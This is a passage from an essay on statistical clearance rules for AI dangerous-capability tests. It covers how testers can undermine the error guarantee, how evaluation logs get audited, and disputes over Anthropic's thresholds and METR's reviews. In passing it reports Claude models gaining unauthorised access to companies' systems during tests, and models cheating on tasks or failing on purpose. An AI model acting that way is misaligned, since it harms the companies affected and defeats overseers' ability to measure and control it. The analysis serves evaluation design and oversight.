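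If the release manager had ended the test after 80 attempts, the result would have been unresolved and the developer would have had to apply the safeguards. The same would be true of a model that had ten successes over the whole budget, because $t(200)$ is 9.

Clearance lets the developer state in its risk assessment that, under the registered procedure and with a 5% error limit, the model succeeds on fewer than 10% of attempts at these tasks. It doesn't require the developer to release the model.

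### How testers can lose the guarantee with the right formula

The easiest way to undermine such a rule is to restart the count. Suppose testers restart it after every success and clear the model the first time it fails 43 attempts in a row. A model exactly at the danger level then has a 17% chance of being cleared within 200 attempts, and about a two-in-three chance within 1,000. Each count follows the formula, but every restart adds another chance of clearing a dangerous model.

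Some restarts are legitimate. If the testers find that half the tasks were impossible because of a software fault, the failures on those tasks are worthless and the count has to restart. A framework can allow for this by splitting the error limit beforehand, for example into 4% for the first count and 1% for a single restart. The first count then needs 46 clean attempts instead of 43, and the restart needs 62. The testers should also have to publish the abandoned count and the reason for abandoning it.

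Leaving out interrupted runs is harder to notice. A model that gets deep into a simulated network puts more strain on it than one that gets stuck at the first login page, so crashes may be more common in attempts that were about to succeed. Suppose a model would succeed on 12% of attempts, but half of the attempts that would have succeeded crash first. If the testers drop the crashed runs, they record 6 successes in every 94 attempts, or 6.4%, and with enough attempts they are certain to clear a model above the danger level. Item 5 prevents this only if the log contains every run. The machine that starts the attempts should therefore number each one before the model sees the task, so a missing run leaves a gap in the sequence.

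Testers might also try several procedures and report the most favourable result. With three sets of prompts and tools, each giving a true success rate of exactly 10%, the chance that the model is cleared under at least one can reach 14%. In practice the larger problem is that one set may be worse at bringing out the capability. Registering one procedure stops testers from picking the weakest afterwards. A developer that wants to try all three can require the model to be cleared under each, still allowing the full 5% chance of wrongly clearing it in each test, as with several capabilities.

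The last problem is that scoring can be biased. In the example above, suppose a reviewer had read the transcript of the one real success and struck it out because the model exploited an unintended flaw in the simulation. The count would have dropped to one, and the testers would have cleared the model after 70 attempts. The reviewer may well be right, since models do cheat on these tasks. But if reviewers read only the successes, their corrections can only lower the count. The framework should define cheating before testing begins, and reviewers should also read a sample of failures, without knowing the running total. If the scoring program proves faulty, the testers should rescore every attempt and clear the model only if it passes under both the old and the new scoring.

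The developer can register the task pool, prompts and scoring program without revealing them by giving an outside body a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them. The registration should also record which version of the framework is in force, so that later amendments apply only to models whose testing hasn't begun.

### Who checks the log

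The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the staff who assess a model from those who develop it. That helps, but outsiders also need a way to check whether the log is complete. Even a developer trying to be thorough can lose track of its own runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of a search that missed some records. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An auditor could check 200 numbered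 attempts much more easily, and could compare the log with the developer's computing bills.

Auditors' access has improved. According to a Japanese news report, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

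Publishing the evidence is still a problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. A count of successes should be easier to publish, because knowing that a model succeeded once in 90 attempts doesn't help a competitor build a better one.

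### The argument over numerical thresholds

Gekker and colleagues want developers to agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, so that experts can easily tell afterwards whether a model has exceeded them. They consider disputes at the design stage far less harmful than disputes over a finished result.

Anthropic's thresholds have changed often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the company's August Risk Report lists new definitions for two thresholds, automated AI research and novel weapons. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, the policy before February had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised that, at that threshold, it would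 make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February version dropped this promise and kept only the next threshold up, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about the rewrite. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the company had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

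Amodei has a point, since keeping a badly chosen threshold doesn't make it better. But a developer can fix the threshold for the model it is about to test and stay free to change it for future models. Registration binds the developer only for that one test, which is a much smaller commitment than promising in 2023 how it will judge models in 2026.

A numerical threshold can still be disputed, as happened with Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from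 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The dispute arose because the policy set a numerical threshold but didn't say how to handle uncertainty in the estimate. Under a rule like $t(n)$, an estimate just below the threshold is never enough for clearance, and an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error would be unresolved. A rule for speed of progress would need different mathematics, since there are no attempts to count, but it could assign the burden of proof in the same way.

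Outside critics have asked more generally for claims that are easier to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. IFP, a policy institute, proposes specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds based on careful analysis. It would encourage companies that exceed a threshold to redirect resources.

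### What a number doesn't settle

In February 2026, Anthropic explained why it had found fixed capability levels disappointing. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models do well on most quick, easy tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

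The specimen clause wouldn't have helped much. If a model succeeds on its first two attempts, the second betting account reaches 37 and the testers can immediately declare the model dangerous. The verdict is statistically sound, since a model with a 10% success rate would succeed on both attempts only 1% of the time. But "dangerous" here just means that the model succeeds on more than 10% of attempts at these tasks. If the tasks are biology questions that many harmless models can also answer, the testers learn nothing new from the verdict.

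*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for AI research have also saturated, and that the company still rated the risk as low but with noticeably less conviction. Numerical clearance rules are most useful for capabilities that models mostly lack, and there are fewer such capabilities every year.

Fixed thresholds can also give developers bad incentives. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold under its old policy, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A rule like $t(n)$ makes the declaration harder to avoid once testing has begun, but developers still have an incentive to choose a high danger level or a pool of very hard tasks when designing the test. An outside body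 should therefore set, or at least approve, the danger level and the task pool.

Precise numbers can also mislead, because readers could easily mistake a 5% error limit on a poorly understood test for a 5% limit on the risk itself. Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk, the risk that AI systems escape human control, as in its early stages at best, with no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature and would rather see companies and outside investigators produce much more concrete evidence.

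In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

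The last criticism is about statistical power, even though no count of successes was involved. The concern is how often the method would have reached the same reassuring conclusion about a dangerous model. A clearance rule establishes that rate for the capability it tests. This is valuable when an argument for low risk depends mainly on what models can't do, provided the models aren't failing on purpose. But a count of successes can't show whether a capable model has good intentions, and more of the argument will have to depend on those intentions as capabilities grow.

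The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review of their work.

### One input to an overall judgment

A developer could use the rule within a broader risk assessment, but the guarantee holds only if the rest of the assessment can't make the decision less strict. Suppose the developer releases a model without safeguards only if both the testers and the risk assessors approve. The assessors can then block a release but can't override the testers' refusal, so the chance of releasing a model that is dangerous on the test is still at most 5%.

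If the assessors can override an unresolved result, the 5% limit no longer holds. Suppose they do so half the time for a model exactly at the danger level. The testers clear such a model at most 5% of the time, and the assessors release half of the rest, so the developer could release it without safeguards more than 50% of the time. An override may still be reasonable if there is good evidence from other sources, but the developer should then publish the unresolved result with the reasons for overriding it, and stop citing the 5% limit.

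Anthropic's current policy allows for such a rule. In the policy's section on automated research, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. A count of successes on research tasks could be one of these. Williams and Freund note that an outside party already reviews the company's compliance with the policy's main procedural commitments every year. That reviewer could also check the registration and the log.

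A developer that adopted the rule could make a claim that outsiders can check without trusting its judgment. This matters because METR has more than once agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk while rejecting its argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* likewise found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. The developer could also show that it hadn't moved the threshold after seeing the result. For a clearly safe model, following the rule would cost a few thousand dollars and take a few days.

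A developer that adopted such a rule would mainly lose the freedom to interpret an awkward result. A model with a true success rate of 5% averages ten successes in 200 attempts, one more than the specimen clause allows at the end of the budget, so its test could easily end unresolved even though the model is well below the danger level. The developer would then have to pay for a longer test or add safeguards that the model may not need. Competitors without such a rule could release a similar model based on a written argument, which gives each developer a reason to wait until a regulator requires the rule of everyone.
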